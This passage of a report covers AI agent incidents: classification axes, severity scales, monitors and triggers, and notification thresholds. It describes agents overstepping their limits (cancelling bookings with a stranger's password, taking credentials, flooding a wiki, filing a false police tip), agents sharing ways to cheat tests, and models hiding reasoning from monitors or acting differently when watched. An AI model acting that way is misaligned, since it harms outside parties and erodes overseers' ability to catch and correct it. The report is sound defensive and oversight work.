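This is probably the best of these schemes for a follow-up report, because each cause suggests a different repair. It is too slow for a first notice, since it requires full logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools. The logs may also be deleted before anyone investigates. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and kept none for some customers under agreements with them. The broker's engineer found the cancellations after 63 days, so if the broker had relied on a 30-day store, nobody could have checked whether an injected prompt caused them.

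The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, wrote its incident response framework mainly for defenders, so it organised the framework around attacks on AI systems, such as prompt injection and data poisoning. The framework is useful when an agent has been attacked, but it fits less well when an agent misbehaves without an attacker.

### Five axes

For notification, an operator can combine parts of these schemes into five questions. Somebody can estimate the answer to each from partial logs, and "unknown" is always acceptable.

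1. Did anyone instruct the action? The possible answers are the operator, an attacker or nobody. An attacker brings in the security team. If nobody instructed it, the developer needs to know, since the model may be at fault.
2. What limit did the agent breach? It may have got past a technical barrier, disobeyed a written instruction or crossed a line that the operator took for granted.
3. What did it affect outside the operator? It may have affected nothing, read or copied something, changed something, or harmed a person. This answer identifies the affected parties.
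4. Can anyone undo the effect, and until when?
5. How far has it spread? It may have happened in one session, in several, or at many operators that use the same model.

The second question is the easiest to answer dishonestly, because the operator decides after the event what its implicit limits were and may find it convenient to say there were none. The remedy is to write limits down beforehand, and the key practices include giving agents instructions that clearly identify the task's scope and restrictions. No list will cover everything, so the implicit category is still needed. A fair test for an implicit limit is whether the operator would have said no if the agent had asked.

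It is more useful to record reversibility as a deadline than as a yes or no. The carrier can restore the clinic's booking only until the lorry leaves. The owner of a copied password can make the copy worthless by changing the password, but only if someone tells them it was copied. In both cases the person who can undo the damage works outside the company that caused it, which is why reversibility matters so much for notification.

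Operators will find the fifth question the hardest, because each sees only its own agents. The OECD form instead has a question about how broadly the system is in use, from a pilot project to deployment across sectors and countries. An operator can usually answer it on the first day, and the answer puts a rough ceiling on the number of places affected, though it doesn't measure how often the fault occurs.

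An engineer at the broker could write the first classification in a few lines. The engineer would record that, as far as the broker knows, nobody instructed the agent to do this, and that it crossed an implicit limit when it cancelled forty bookings in another company's system. The carrier can restore the clinic's bookings until 9 March, and how far the problem has spread is unknown. The cancellations and the 9 March deadline are enough to show that the clinic should be told today.

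### Three cases from 2026

The table applies the axes to three of the year's cases, using what is now public.

| Axis | Medicare portal | German wiki | Philadelphia police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed? | No; the task was to find spending figures | Apparently not | Debatable |
| Limit breached | At least an implicit one | At least an implicit one | An implicit one |
| Outside effect | The agent retrieved data, including credentials | Roughly 18,000 posts on someone else's site | A false tip in the police system |
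| Reversible? | Partly; the agency can change passwords | Yes; the owner can delete the posts | Yes, until a detective acts on the tip |
| Spread | Related activity at other Australian bodies | Many posts; number of agents unknown | One known tip |

On the first axis, the police tip seems better classified as uninstructed, because nobody directed the model to tell the police something false. A careful reader could disagree and say that the model did as it was told and the instructions were bad, since Anthropic had not prohibited submitting forms. By the key practices' definition, the event would then not be a control incident. But agents nearly always act in pursuit of something their operator asked for, so if a general instruction covered every step taken under it, almost nothing an agent does would count as uninstructed.

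In the Medicare case, a reader could count the activity at other Australian bodies as one fault that had spread or as several separate events. OpenAI decided that the activity at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare did not call for disclosure, which may be right as a judgment about outside effects. But on the second axis, the agents' failed attempts to get around the institute's access controls are at least a near-miss. An operator that considers only effects would not tell the institute, while one that also considers limits probably would.

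How serious the wiki posts look depends on which axis one starts from. A scheme based on harm would rank them low because the site was dormant. But the agents had changed someone else's website thousands of times, and they were sharing ways to cheat on tests, which other developers would want to know. Using the axes, one can identify the site's owner as someone to notify without deciding whether this was "security" or "misalignment".

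Disagreements like these are tolerable if they don't change who gets a notice. An operator can find out how often they do by having two people classify the same past cases separately and comparing the results.

### Severity

Five answers are a lot for a busy official to take in, so most organisations will also want a single severity score. The agencies advise each organisation to set its own scores for control incidents and near-misses, so one lab's "level 3" may not currently mean the same as another's. The agencies leave further work on these scores for the future.

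The US government's scoring system for cyber incidents offers a model for classifying agent incidents, but it has drawbacks. It gives each category a weight and averages the results into a score from zero to 100. US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, a version anyone can try, warns that unanswered categories count as zero, so the score is inaccurate until the user has filled in all of them. Most answers are missing in the first hour of an agent incident, so a score built this way would be lowest when the operator knew least. Averaging also hides extremes. With five equally weighted categories, an event that scores 100 for harm to people and zero for everything else gets an overall score of 20.

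A scale for notification should therefore take the worst credible answer instead of the average. One version might have five levels.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A near-miss | The agent tries the carrier's password and the login fails |
| 1 | The agent breached a limit but affected nobody outside the operator | An agent takes over one of its operator's own servers |
| 2 | An outside effect that someone can still put right | A false police tip sits in a spam folder |
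| 3 | An outside effect that nobody can undo, or that will become permanent before the affected party is likely to notice | The clinic's cancelled delivery |
| 4 | Serious harm to people or an essential service, or level 3 effects in many places | Clinics across a country lose deliveries to the same fault |

The level can change without the agent doing anything more. If the police filter had let the tip through, the tip would have been at level 3 from the day it arrived.

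The best-known public scale of this kind is the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which the International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced in 1990. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, with each level roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Raters score an event on its effects on people and the environment, the state of the barriers inside the plant, and how many layers of protection failed, and the highest score becomes the event's level. A near-miss in which safety systems failed but no radiation escaped can therefore reach level 3.

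INES did badly when speed mattered most. Japan's regulator rated the Fukushima accident at level 4 on 12 March 2011, raised it to 5 on 18 March, and reached 7 only on 12 April. France's nuclear safety authority had rated it 6 on 15 March. Countries rate their own accidents, which gives them an incentive to start low, though early information from a damaged plant is also poor. Another common complaint is that the scale stops at 7. Fukushima and Chernobyl both have that rating, although Fukushima released perhaps a tenth as much radioactive material.

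AI companies would have the same temptation to start with a low rating, and they would face less outside scrutiny than a nuclear plant. An operator can limit the damage by labelling its first rating as provisional and sending the five answers with it, so that a recipient who disagrees can work out a different rating. The operator should also never delay a notice to settle the rating, because the clinic can act on "your delivery is cancelled" without knowing whether that is a 3 or a 4.

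### Intent and deception

Some people will object that these axes leave out the most important thing, the agent's intent. An agent that misread a booking system and one that deliberately concealed what it was doing call for very different responses. But nobody can tell them apart in an hour, and attempts to do so may take months or may never succeed.

An operator can classify an agent's actions before explaining them, though the objection is right about the timing. Ezell and colleagues take this approach even when analysing causes, defining cognitive errors as observable flaws in an agent's output or behaviour without assuming that it has a human-like mind. None of the five axes depends on what the agent wanted. Even the question about instructions concerns what the operator and others told the agent, which is in the logs if they were kept.

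Agents often write out their reasoning as they work, and it is worth reading for early evidence of intent. Ezell and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's models wrote about cheating on a task before they did it. But they point out that such reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, and that training which penalises models for writing about cheating can lead them to hide it. An innocent-looking explanation is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong. A written plan to evade a control is much stronger evidence that something is wrong, and should be quoted in the notice without a verdict on what the agent "meant".

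This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. Whether an event was a near-miss depends on what the agent would have done next, which is partly a judgment about its tendencies. Deception can also make the other answers wrong, because an operator that relies on the agent's account of what it touched may record no outside effect when there was one. The operator can at least check that account against logs the agent couldn't alter. If the two conflict, the safest entry for outside effects is "unknown" until the carrier has checked its own records.

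## Setting automatic triggers

The broker's engineer found the forty cancellations by reading logs, nine weeks too late. A trigger is a rule that turns monitoring data into an alert without a person having to notice the problem first. Several kinds of trigger could have caught the cancellations, some much sooner than others.

| Trigger | What sets it off in the broker's case | When it fires |
|---|---|---|
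| Fixed rule | The agent contacts the carrier's booking system, which is not on its list of permitted addresses | 2 March, before the login |
| AI monitor | The session record shows a password from an old email, then forty cancellations | 2 March, within minutes |
| Count across copies of the model | Agents at other operators start doing the same thing | Hours or days after the fault spreads |
| Outside complaint | The carrier or the clinic rings to ask what happened | 9 March or a little before |

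Partnership on AI recommends combining checks before an action, during it and across several steps, because no single check catches every kind of failure. It bases this partly on the experience of other safety-critical industries. The most detailed measurements of how well such checks work on agents come from companies testing their own products.

### What to record

All of these triggers except complaints depend on logs. For each action, the log must record the time, the session, the model version, the tool the agent called and its exact inputs, the address it contacted, the credential it used and the result. It must also include the user's instructions, because nobody can tell whether an action was part of the task without them.

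Ordinary software monitoring mostly counts errors and measures response times, so it misses much of this. AAIF, a foundation that supports open agent software, points out that a run can finish with a clean status code and no errors even though the agent called the wrong tool or used stale data. Partnership on AI found in *The Observability Gap in AI Agents* that frameworks for building agents don't consistently produce the records companies need for monitoring. An operator should therefore check what its framework records before writing any rules, because a rule about stray passwords won't work if the log doesn't show which password the agent used.

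Recording everything agents do is expensive. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes a bank that uses agents to take on new clients. If the bank logged every model call, reasoning step and tool call, storing and processing the data would become impractically expensive, and other companies would still hold some of it. The paper suggests logging less detail and monitoring high-stakes agents more heavily. It cites network security, where engineers may log one packet in every 1,000.

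Sampling is a good way to estimate how common something is but a poor way to catch rare events. If ten sessions a day go wrong and the operator keeps one session in 1,000, it has about a 1% chance of keeping any of that day's ten. A safer way to store less is to keep a short record of every action, and the full text only for sessions in which the agent affected something outside the operator's own systems.

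AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud-computing business, advises companies to check that they keep logs for at least as long as they take, on average, to detect an incident. This minimum is low because many incidents take longer than average to detect, and the average excludes incidents the company hasn't found.

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule compares an action with a list or a limit. It might fire when an agent contacts an unlisted address, pays someone it has never paid before, cancels more than five records in an hour or uses a credential that the operator didn't issue for the task. The comparison takes milliseconds and almost no computing power, so software can make it before the action goes ahead. The person who receives the alert also knows exactly what triggered it.

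NIST, NSA and CISA recommend restricting agents to a strict list of permitted addresses where possible and routing all necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway. A list of permitted addresses is stronger than a list of forbidden ones because the broker would never have thought to forbid this carrier. The gateway also keeps its own record of the traffic, which an agent can't easily change from the machine it runs on. The agencies also recommend a written policy that sets out the response to defined scenarios, with software to enforce it automatically.

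Fixed rules don't check whether an action makes sense for the task. The false police tip, for example, broke none of the rules Anthropic had given the model. An operator can add a rule after each surprise, but the next surprise will probably be different.

Rules also tend to loosen because they get in the way of work. Claude Code is a tool in which Anthropic's models write and run software on a user's computer. By default, the tool asked the user's permission before many actions until Anthropic began changing that default in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written standing permissions for some commands. Many of these permissions were so broad that an agent could run practically anything. Operators could put an expiry date on every exception, so that somebody has to justify renewing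 it.

### Monitors that read whole sessions

An AI monitor reads the record of a session and judges whether the agent's actions fit what the user asked for. It can catch problems even when each step looks normal on its own. The broker's agent read an email, logged in to a booking system and cancelled duplicates, and a fixed rule might allow all three actions. A person or monitor would have to read the steps together to notice that the agent had used another company's password.

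According to CyberScoop, METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October 2026 that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor their models in testing because of the volume of data. Experts who spoke to the outlet favoured a mixture of human oversight, technical controls and AI.

The best public figures on such a monitor concern "auto mode" in Claude Code, which replaces the user's approval with an automated check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that harmless actions such as reading files skip the check, as do edits inside the user's own project. For any other action, a model quickly decides whether to allow or block it, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it decides to block, the same model reviews the action again, this time reasoning before it decides.

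Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real actions by agents its employees used, and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overstepping actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick check, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

The reasoning step therefore removes most of the false alarms but causes more misses. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it could take "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to some code) as permission to overwrite shared history. The broker's case has the same difficulty, since the task really was to cancel duplicate bookings.

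Developers disagree about how much of a session a monitor should read. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations, so that a persuasive one can't sway the check, and the results that tools return. Including both made the check worse at catching overstepping. Inside OpenAI, by contrast, monitors read the full record, including the model's written reasoning, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). The reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out, but only if the model writes the plan down. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning. Anthropic regards the two methods as complementary, and that seems right for developers that can run both. Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being watched, so a monitor's results in testing may not carry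 over to ordinary use.

OpenAI now applies this kind of monitoring to all use of Astra outside the company that involves tool calls, which it says takes significant compute. The amount needed may fall. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the overhead of a different safety classifier from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a heavier analysis only on the small share that the check flagged. That classifier looks for forbidden content in a model's output, so the reduction might be smaller for agents.

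### Why nearly all the alerts are false

Suppose a hypothetical model runs 10 million sessions a day, ten of them anomalous, and a monitor catches 90% of the anomalous sessions but wrongly flags 0.1% of the normal ones. Each day it raises about 9 true alerts and 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 1,000 is real. At five minutes per alert, reading them all would take more than 100 full-time reviewers.

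In general, if a fraction *p* of sessions is anomalous, and the monitor catches a fraction *s* of those and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the rest, then

share of alerts that are true = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *p* is one in a million, so the share of alerts that are true depends almost entirely on *f*. Catching every anomalous session would add one true alert a day and leave the 10,000 false ones. For half the alerts to be true, the monitor would have to wrongly flag fewer than one normal session in a million.

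A cheaper way to reduce false alerts is to add a second reviewer, which could be a slower and more expensive AI model. If it keeps 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones, about 8 true alerts and 100 false ones remain. Roughly one in 13 is then real, and one or two people can read them all in a day. However, the two stages together miss about two in ten anomalous sessions, compared with one in ten for the first stage alone.

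This calculation assumes that the two stages err independently, so that the reviewer does as well on the sessions the monitor flags as on sessions in general. That is optimistic, because a normal session that looks suspicious to one model will often look suspicious to another. Anthropic's results for auto mode provide a rough test of the assumption. The reasoning step kept about 89% of the true alarms from the quick check, close to the invented figure, but it also kept about 5% of the false ones. At that rate, the 10,000 false alerts would shrink to about 470 instead of 100. Anthropic used the same model and nearly the same instructions for both steps, so an operator might do better with a reviewer from another developer, or one that reads different parts of the record.

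### Counting across every copy of a model

Even if nobody can read ten thousand alerts individually, counting them is still useful. If agents at hundreds of operators start using other companies' passwords in the same week, each case may look like a fluke, but the total will rise. Usually only the developer can see that total.

Suppose the developer sorts flags into categories, and the category for unusual logins normally gets 20 an hour. If flags arrive independently at a steady average rate of λ an hour, the number in an hour follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of exactly *x* flags is e^(−λ) λ^*x* / *x*!. With λ = 20, the developer can choose a limit based on how often it will accept a false alarm.

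| Alert when an hour has | Chance in a normal hour | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 31 flags or more | 1.3% | 3 days |
| 36 flags or more | 0.08% | 52 days |
| 40 flags or more | 0.005% | 2 years |

A limit of 36 would rarely cause a false alarm in one category, but a developer that applied it to 200 such categories would have about four false alarms a day.

The hourly limit works well for sudden jumps but poorly for small, lasting rises. If a fault pushes the rate from 20 to 25 an hour and keeps it there, each hour has only a 2.2% chance of reaching 36. The alert would take about 44 hours on average, because the limit applies to each hour's count separately, without using evidence from earlier hours.

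A running-sum test, known as CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), keeps that evidence. Each hour the software adds the new flags to a running sum and subtracts 22.5, which is midway between the normal rate and the rise that the developer wants to find. If the sum falls below zero, the software resets it to zero. If the sum reaches 25, it raises an alert. In symbols, the sum after hour *t* is

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *x*(*t*) − 22.5)

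where *x*(*t*) is the number of flags in that hour. At the normal rate the sum tends to fall by 2.5 an hour, so it stays near zero. At 25 flags an hour it tends to rise by 2.5, so it reaches the alert level after about ten hours. False alarms would come very roughly once every two months, about as often as with the hourly limit of 36. Here is an invented run in which the rate has just risen:

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
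|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 26 | 22 | 27 | 24 | 29 | 23 | 28 | 21 | 28 |
| Running sum | 3.5 | 3 | 7.5 | 9 | 15.5 | 16 | 21.5 | 20 | 25.5 |

No hourly count comes near 36, but the running sum crosses 25 in the ninth hour. The hourly limit is still worth keeping for emergencies. If 45 flags arrived in one hour, the hourly limit would trigger immediately, while a running sum that started from zero would reach only 22.5 and could not trigger until the next hour.

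In the earlier invented example, a fault occurred 200 times a day, spread over 5,000 operators, and took nine weeks to discover. A monitor that caught 90% of the occurrences would add 7.5 flags an hour to the category, and the running sum would reach 25 in about five hours.

Real counts vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts. People use agents more on weekday mornings, and one customer may start 500 copies of the same job, which sets off the same flag 500 times. If such bursts doubled the variance of the hourly count, the limit of 36 could give a false alarm about every three days instead of every 52. Developers can reduce these false alarms by counting flags per million sessions, comparing each hour with the same hour in earlier weeks, and counting affected operators instead of flags. They also need to recalculate the normal rate whenever they update the monitor, since a new version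 may flag more or less of the same behaviour.

Microsoft advises companies to watch for shifts in their classifiers' confidence and anomalies in their AI systems' outputs. Confidence is worth tracking because sessions may start to look more suspicious on average before many of them are flagged. But counts of any kind are nearly useless for detecting a single bad event, since an agent that cancels one clinic's delivery adds only one flag to a busy hour.

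### Complaints from outside

Complaints usually come last, but they can reveal failures that nobody thought to write a rule for. To use complaints as a trigger, an operator has to connect them to its agents' logs. The carrier doesn't know an agent was involved, so it will report that somebody logged in at nine on Monday and cancelled forty bookings. If the complaint form asks which system was involved and when, software can search the logs for that system and time, then open an alert with the matching sessions attached.

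A match deserves far more attention than an ordinary flag. A stranger has reported harm at a particular place and time, and the log shows that an agent was there then, so the chance of a real incident is probably much higher than one in 13.

Microsoft also recommends monitoring for spikes in the number of user reports. This makes sense for faults that annoy many customers, but the clinic isn't a customer of the broker or the developer and will complain once, if at all. One complaint from an outsider should be enough to raise an alert if it matches a log.

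### Pausing the agent or only raising an alert

A trigger can hold an action until someone approves it, or let the agent carry on while a person looks into the alert. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra for outside developers runs asynchronously, so the agent doesn't wait for the result. This keeps the agent fast, but the agent can do a lot before anyone responds. Microsoft warns that a gap in a safety classifier can lead to thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees the first. Srikumar and Nguyen cite an internal Meta agent that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it.

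Pausing an agent can also do harm. AWS cautions that killing an agent corrupts the state of systems that depend on its work. Suppose the broker's agent moves a booking by cancelling the old one and then making a new one. If a trigger stops it between those steps, the clinic has no delivery, which is what the trigger was meant to prevent. AWS also observes that its customers improvise containment during an incident. The operator should decide beforehand where its agent can safely stop and who will finish or reverse a half-completed task.

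False alarms matter more when they stop work. If a check wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and errs independently each time, an agent that takes 200 checked actions has about a 55% chance of at least one wrong block. In Anthropic's auto mode, a blocked agent therefore receives a refusal with the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The software stops the agent only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. It then asks the user, or ends the session if nobody is there to ask. Because the agent handles most false alarms without involving the user, the check can be much stricter than people would tolerate if every block interrupted them.

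This design can hide near-misses from the user. An agent might try a stranger's password, get blocked and then finish the job properly. The user sees a completed task and never hears about the attempt, though other operators' agents might be doing the same thing. An attempt to use someone else's credentials should raise an alert even when the block works.

Partnership on AI suggests basing the strength of an agent's controls on the stakes of its actions, whether anyone can reverse them, and its "affordances", meaning what its design allows it to do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions. By that test, the broker's agent should wait for approval before it cancels anything in another company's system. If it only reads an unfamiliar public webpage, an entry in the hourly count is probably enough. For the many actions in between, the operator can set an alert that pauses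 the agent if nobody answers within, say, 15 minutes. If everyone misses an alert on a Saturday night, some work is lost, but the agent doesn't run unsupervised all weekend.

### Getting a person to read the alert

People who see many alerts stop reading them carefully. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for what the testers thought was a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one ordinary permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

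The testers caught the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic sells auto mode and published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers were also working in a mock environment with nothing to lose, so engineers guarding a real system would probably do better than 13.6%. The decline over the session is harder to dismiss, because the stakes were equally low throughout.

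The study also suggests that people and software tend to miss the same dangerous commands. Auto mode let through 116 of them, and the testers caught 6 of those, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked. If the errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people to catch as well, so adding a human reviewer helps less than multiplying the two miss rates would suggest.

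Weaker evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But people who choose manual approval may do different work, which could explain some of the gap.

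Security teams have struggled with this for years. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a figure that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout, and say analysts face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss critical ones. An alert about an agent can take longer to judge than a typical security alert, because the reviewer may need to know the business. A freight clerk could tell at a glance that the forty bookings weren't duplicates, but a security analyst might not.

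People can review requests carefully when the decision matters. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run a single action, but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Plans come up less often and give the user something to think about. This suggests sending reviewers few alerts, each with enough context to support a decision: what the user asked for, what the agent did, which trigger fired and what the reviewer can still stop.

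An operator should set its alert thresholds according to how many alerts its reviewers can read carefully. If two reviewers can handle 100 a day, the thresholds should produce about 100, and the operator should work out how many real events it will miss as a result. If that number is unacceptable, the operator needs more reviewers or a better monitor. If it lowers the thresholds without adding reviewers, the same two people will have more alerts than they can read carefully and will start skimming.

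Each alert also needs a named person to answer it within a time limit, and a second person who gets it if the first doesn't respond. Whoever answers must be able to pause the agent without asking permission, and needs written criteria for doing so, which OpenAI's on-call staff lacked in June. Whether to then report the alert outside the company is a separate decision that the reviewer shouldn't have to make alone.

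### Finding out what the monitor misses

NIST, NSA and CISA treat validating and securing monitors as a separate practice from monitoring. Validation is hard because alerts provide no information about the events that didn't trigger one. In the invented example, both stages miss two anomalous sessions a day out of 10 million, so someone reading unflagged sessions at random would have to read about five million to find one.

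The practical alternative is to plant test cases and count how many produce an alert. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, did this for auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the attacks that had succeeded, and Apollo retested it on a set Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

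Operators should rerun the whole set of planted cases after every change to a monitor, because an improvement can also make it miss things it used to catch. The resulting miss rate is only a guide. Anthropic points out that Apollo's attacks were more malicious than anything Anthropic's models would do unprompted, and an agent that oversteps while trying to be helpful may be harder to spot. Planting a case every day is still worthwhile because it also shows whether the monitor has stopped working altogether, which would otherwise look the same as a day with no incidents.

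## Deciding when to notify

Suppose that on the morning of 2 March a reviewer at the broker opens an alert and sees forty cancellations in another company's booking system. The cancellations might be legitimate, so the broker can either investigate first or call the clinic and the carrier immediately, which may prove unnecessary. The notification threshold is the level of severity and evidence at which the broker must tell someone outside the company, even if it hasn't finished investigating.

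Weather forecasters make this kind of choice with a simple rule called the cost-loss model. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI forecasting system, traces the rule to work from 1952 and 1977.

### The basic rule

Let *p* be the probability that the event is real, *C* the cost of a notice, and *L* the loss that early notice would avert if the event is real. *C* includes the time the recipient spends checking as well as the sender's own time. An operator that notifies pays *C* either way. One that stays silent saves *C*, but on average gives up *p* × *L* in avoidable losses. It should therefore notify when

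*p* × *L* > *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / *L*

If a notice costs $20,000 and early warning would avert $2 million in losses, the operator should notify whenever the chance that the event is real exceeds 1%. At 5%, not notifying costs $100,000 on average, five times the cost of the notice. It helps to do this calculation because many people would feel that a 5% suspicion is too weak to bother a stranger with.

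Nobody will know *p* or *L* accurately, but this often doesn't matter. A reviewer who estimates a 30% chance could be ten times too high and still be right to notify. When the estimate is close to the threshold, the wrong choice does little harm because notifying and not notifying are about equally good.

More important, the broker pays for the notice and may face a lawsuit afterwards, while the clinic bears the loss. If the broker counted only its own money, *L* would be close to zero and the broker would never notify. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with developers, who see most hazards first but have the least incentive to report them. The rule gives sensible answers only if *L* includes everyone's losses and *C* excludes harm to the notifier's reputation. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018)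 models when intelligence analysts should raise an alert, and likewise excludes the analysts' own preferences from the calculation.

The clinic also knows its potential loss better than the broker does. If the notice gives a rough probability, the clinic can use its own threshold to decide whether to reorder.

### How delay changes the answer

*L* is only the loss that the recipient can still avert, so it shrinks with time. In the clinic's case it might shrink like this (the figures are invented):

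| When the notice arrives | Loss still avertable | Notify if the chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 2 March | $2,000,000 | 1% |
| Thursday 5 March | $1,000,000 | 2% |
| Saturday 7 March | $200,000 | 10% |
| Sunday 8 March | $40,000 | 50% |
| Tuesday 10 March | $10,000 | No level of certainty is enough |

The last row shows a flaw in the rule, which is that a notice stops being worth sending if the operator delays long enough. The clinic still has a right to know why its delivery failed, and it may have a claim for compensation. The calculation is a good guide to how urgently to notify, but a confirmed event with an outside effect warrants a notice even when the notice can no longer prevent any harm.

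The basic rule also compares notifying only with never notifying, whereas the real alternative is usually to notify tomorrow. Suppose another day of investigation would settle whether the event is real. If it turns out to be false, waiting has saved the cost of a notice. If it is real, the broker pays *C* tomorrow anyway, and the clinic suffers an extra loss *D* that it could have averted today. Waiting is therefore better only when

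*p* × (*C* + *D*) < *C*

With *C* at $20,000 and *D* at $200,000, this holds when *p* is below about 9%. At 5%, waiting costs $11,000 on average and notifying now costs $20,000, so the broker should investigate for the day. At 20%, waiting costs $44,000 on average, so the broker should call the clinic now. These figures assume the investigation finishes on time. If it overruns, the losses keep growing, so the broker should set an end time before starting.

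Briefly reading an alert before notifying anyone is nearly always worthwhile. In the earlier example of two-stage monitoring, about one in 13 of the alerts that remained after the second stage was real. That is well above the basic rule's 1% threshold, so the rule alone would send more than a hundred notices a day. If half an hour of reading would settle whether an alert is real, and the delay would cost the recipient only $2,000 in avoidable losses, reading first is better unless the chance that the alert is real is already above about 91%.

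Once the operator knows that the event is real, waiting can no longer prevent an unnecessary notice. OpenAI's extra weeks of investigating the Medicare breach could improve its account of what happened, but the notice would still be necessary.

### What a false notice costs

If an operator sends notices for cases that have a 1% chance of being real, it will send 99 false notices for every real one among those cases. Recipients may stop paying attention, which would make later notices less useful.

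Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2021), in *Socio-meteorology*, simulated flood warnings over 1,000 years. In their model, trust rises after a correct warning and falls after a false alarm or a missed flood, and people who trust the warnings prepare better. In one run, a series of false alarms in the 430s lowered trust. Forecasters correctly warned of a flood in year 452, but it still did more damage than in a version of the model without trust. The best threshold for issuing a warning stayed fairly high even when protective action was free.

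The cost-loss rule can include this effect. Let *K* be the damage that a false notice does to later ones. The operator should then notify when

*p* × *L* > *C* + (1 − *p*) × *K*

Suppose one false notice makes the clinic two percentage points less likely to act on the next real one, and acting on that one would avert a $2 million loss. *K* is then $40,000, and the threshold rises from 1% to about 2.9%. If the drop is five points, the threshold rises to about 5.7%. Both are still low, so the cry-wolf effect is a reason to be somewhat more selective about sending notices, but not to wait for proof.

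It is also unclear how much false alarms weaken people's response to warnings outside simulations. Sawada and colleagues review studies with conflicting results. One analysis found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms. But in an experiment on salting icy roads, false alarms barely changed what people did, and in one survey, people who perceived more false alarms took more protective action.

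*K* probably varies by recipient too. A clinic might get one such notice in a decade, while a government agency could get them from every operator in the country. An operator can therefore reasonably notify a clinic on weaker evidence than it would need for the agency.

Senders can also warn too readily. *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (2019) presents a game-theoretic model in which, under certain conditions, an authority orders some evacuations even when its detector signals no threat. A company penalized only for failing to notify would similarly be tempted to send some notices even when its monitoring detected no problem.

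### What should set off a notice

Organisations need a test that is simpler than estimating losses in dollars but usually gives the same answer, so that an engineer woken at three in the morning can apply it. Apollo Research warns that a definition of an incident misses real threats if it is too narrow, creates needless work if it is too broad, and takes so long to apply if it is complicated that the harm continues in the meantime.

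There are at least six candidates, and each of them makes mistakes in both directions.

| Notify when | An event this wrongly lets through | An event this wrongly catches |
|---|---|---|
| The event has done harm | An agent copies a carrier's passwords, and nobody has used them yet | An agent pays a supplier twice, and the supplier has already returned the money |
| The agent breached a limit | An agent told to cancel all unconfirmed bookings cancels a clinic's only delivery | An agent opens the wrong folder on its operator's own server |
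| The agent showed a dangerous capability | An agent cancels forty bookings with a password it found, which takes no special skill | A model breaks into a dummy server in a sealed test built for that purpose |
| There was a near-miss | Agents give many customers slightly wrong storage temperatures, with no close call at any point | A gateway blocks an agent's request to an unlisted weather site |
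| The fault affected many copies | One agent cancels one dialysis delivery | Thousands of agents misspell a street name that every driver recognises |
| The news would change the recipient's picture of the risk | An agency already knows of a fault, so the operator tells nobody when it hits a twentieth clinic | An agent starts writing its notes in Latin |

Tests based on harm are common in law, but Arnold and Llerena argue that a law shouldn't require reporting only after an event is found to be dangerous, because working that out often takes information that only a report would bring out. Gomez and colleagues make a related point about cases where the developer can see the event but the harm happens elsewhere. For example, a developer that learns someone has stolen its model may never find out what the thief did with it.

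Near-miss reporting has worked in other industries. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) gives the example of an American nuclear utility that notified its regulator in 2024 because a secondary containment facility had been out of action for eight hours, even though there was no sign of a meltdown. But the nuclear regulator lists which kinds of event are reportable, and a power station has a limited number of safety systems, whereas a busy AI agent might run into a blocked request every few minutes.

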